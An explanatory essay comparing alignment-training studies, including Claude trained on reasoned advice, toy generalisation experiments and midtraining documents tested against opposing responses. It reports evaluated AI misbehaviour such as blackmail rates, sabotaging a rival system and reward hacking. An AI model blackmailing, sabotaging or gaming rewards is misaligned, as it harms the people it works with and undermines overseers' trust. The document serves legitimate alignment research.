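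The demonstrations without the instruction also included reasons. In one, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity and potentially create unpredictable risks". The improved responses contain more of this reasoning, so the comparison is between less and more of it.

The rewriting step in the advice dataset raises the same difficulty. Claude wrote the first drafts with an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Another copy of Claude then rewrote each response to match the constitution more closely. Without this step, the advice barely helped. First drafts of advice about a dilemma normally contain some reasons, so including reasons was probably not enough. Better reasons, better recommendations or a more consistent character could each explain the improvement.

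A cleaner test would keep every action the same and change only the reason. Ludan and colleagues came close when they paired examples with explanations taken from other examples with the same answer, which removed most of the benefit. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports small experiments designed to imitate the Claude study.

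In one of them, a 4-billion-parameter model learned from mathematics questions whose final answers were always boxed. These examples are perfectly confounded, because "box every final answer" and "box answers to mathematics questions" fit them equally well. The two rules differ on questions about other subjects, such as what gift to buy.

| Sentence at the start of each training response | Boxed answers to other questions |
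|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

Naming the general rule made the model generalise almost completely, even when the researchers did not train it on the boxed answer (97.4%). But an irrelevant sentence produced about three-fifths of that improvement, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why. Other irrelevant sentences raised the rate to between 21.5% and 62.5%. Without these irrelevant sentences as a control, one would have credited the entire effect to the content of the reason. The Claude study has no equivalent control.

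In another experiment, the researchers took responses that justified their advice by animals' suffering and replaced that justification with ordinary practical reasons, while keeping the recommendation. Models trained on the altered responses expressed less concern for animals. This experiment separates the reason from the recommendation better than the Claude comparisons do. However, the score measured the concern expressed in the text, so a model that had learned to mention suffering would score higher even if its recommendations were no different.

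The Claude study also lacked a deliberately built confound. A model might refuse to sabotage a rival because it cares about honesty or because it avoids anything that looks like a trap, and the researchers did not design a test in which these two rules would lead to different actions. A broader automated assessment, covering many other situations, offers indirect evidence. Training on dilemmas close to the test reduced misbehaviour on that test without a corresponding improvement in the broader assessment, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score. This would make sense if the dilemmas had taught a narrow rule and the advice a more general one.

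### How far the two findings conflict

The main results of the two studies are compatible. In the Claude study, the reasons and the actions in the training data supported the same behaviour. The collapse in the shipping experiment occurred when examples opposed the stated rule, a condition Kutasov and colleagues did not test. They write that they do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it. Rewards for cheating would be the same kind of conflicting evidence as the 164 examples.

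Training also presented the reasons differently. In the most successful Claude datasets, each response included the reasoning that led to its action. The shipping models were trained on separate documents about the rule and then on answers without reasons, so they had to infer the connection between the two.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested training on documents, which allows a more direct comparison between the studies. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail. Anthropic's researchers present this drop of 46 percentage points as a success, while Baines and colleagues describe a rise of 34 points on the undemonstrated clauses as weak generalisation, so they disagree partly about how reliable a method has to be. The tasks also differed in difficulty. A model can avoid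 blackmail in many ways, but to apply the tie-break by deferrals it must remember an exact rule and use it at the right point.

The studies also differ on what conversation reveals. The Claude models with better knowledge of the constitution also committed less blackmail. Those models were trained on different amounts of material and then received the same later training, whereas the two shipping models were trained on the same documents and differed only in their later examples. Questions about a rule may therefore measure how well a model has learned the documents but fail to detect that later training has changed its behavior.

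Whether the benefit of the documents lasts through reinforcement learning seems to depend on what is rewarded. With Anthropic's documents, the benefit survived training in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. It faded in OpenAI's models, whose later training rewarded correct answers in mathematics and coding, and it was small in the shipping models when both rules earned the same reward. The models, documents and tests also differed, so this pattern is only suggestive.

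The nearest experiment to a direct test is in an appendix by Baines and colleagues. They repeated an earlier midtraining study by Li and colleagues, which used documents explaining a set of principles and the same kind of dilemmas as the Claude study. They then replaced some of the later training responses with responses that opposed the principles. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, misbehaviour changed as follows:

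| Share of opposing responses | With the documents | Without the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents still halved misbehaviour when 2% of the responses opposed them, so they gave more protection than the charter documents had. But when 20% of the responses opposed them, misbehaviour reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, returned to its original level of misbehaviour only when 80% of the responses opposed the documents. These figures, like those from the shipping experiment, come mostly from single training runs. They suggest that the amount of contrary evidence needed to override a stated reason varies greatly between models and tasks, and that the 2% that was enough to override the charter is not a general threshold.
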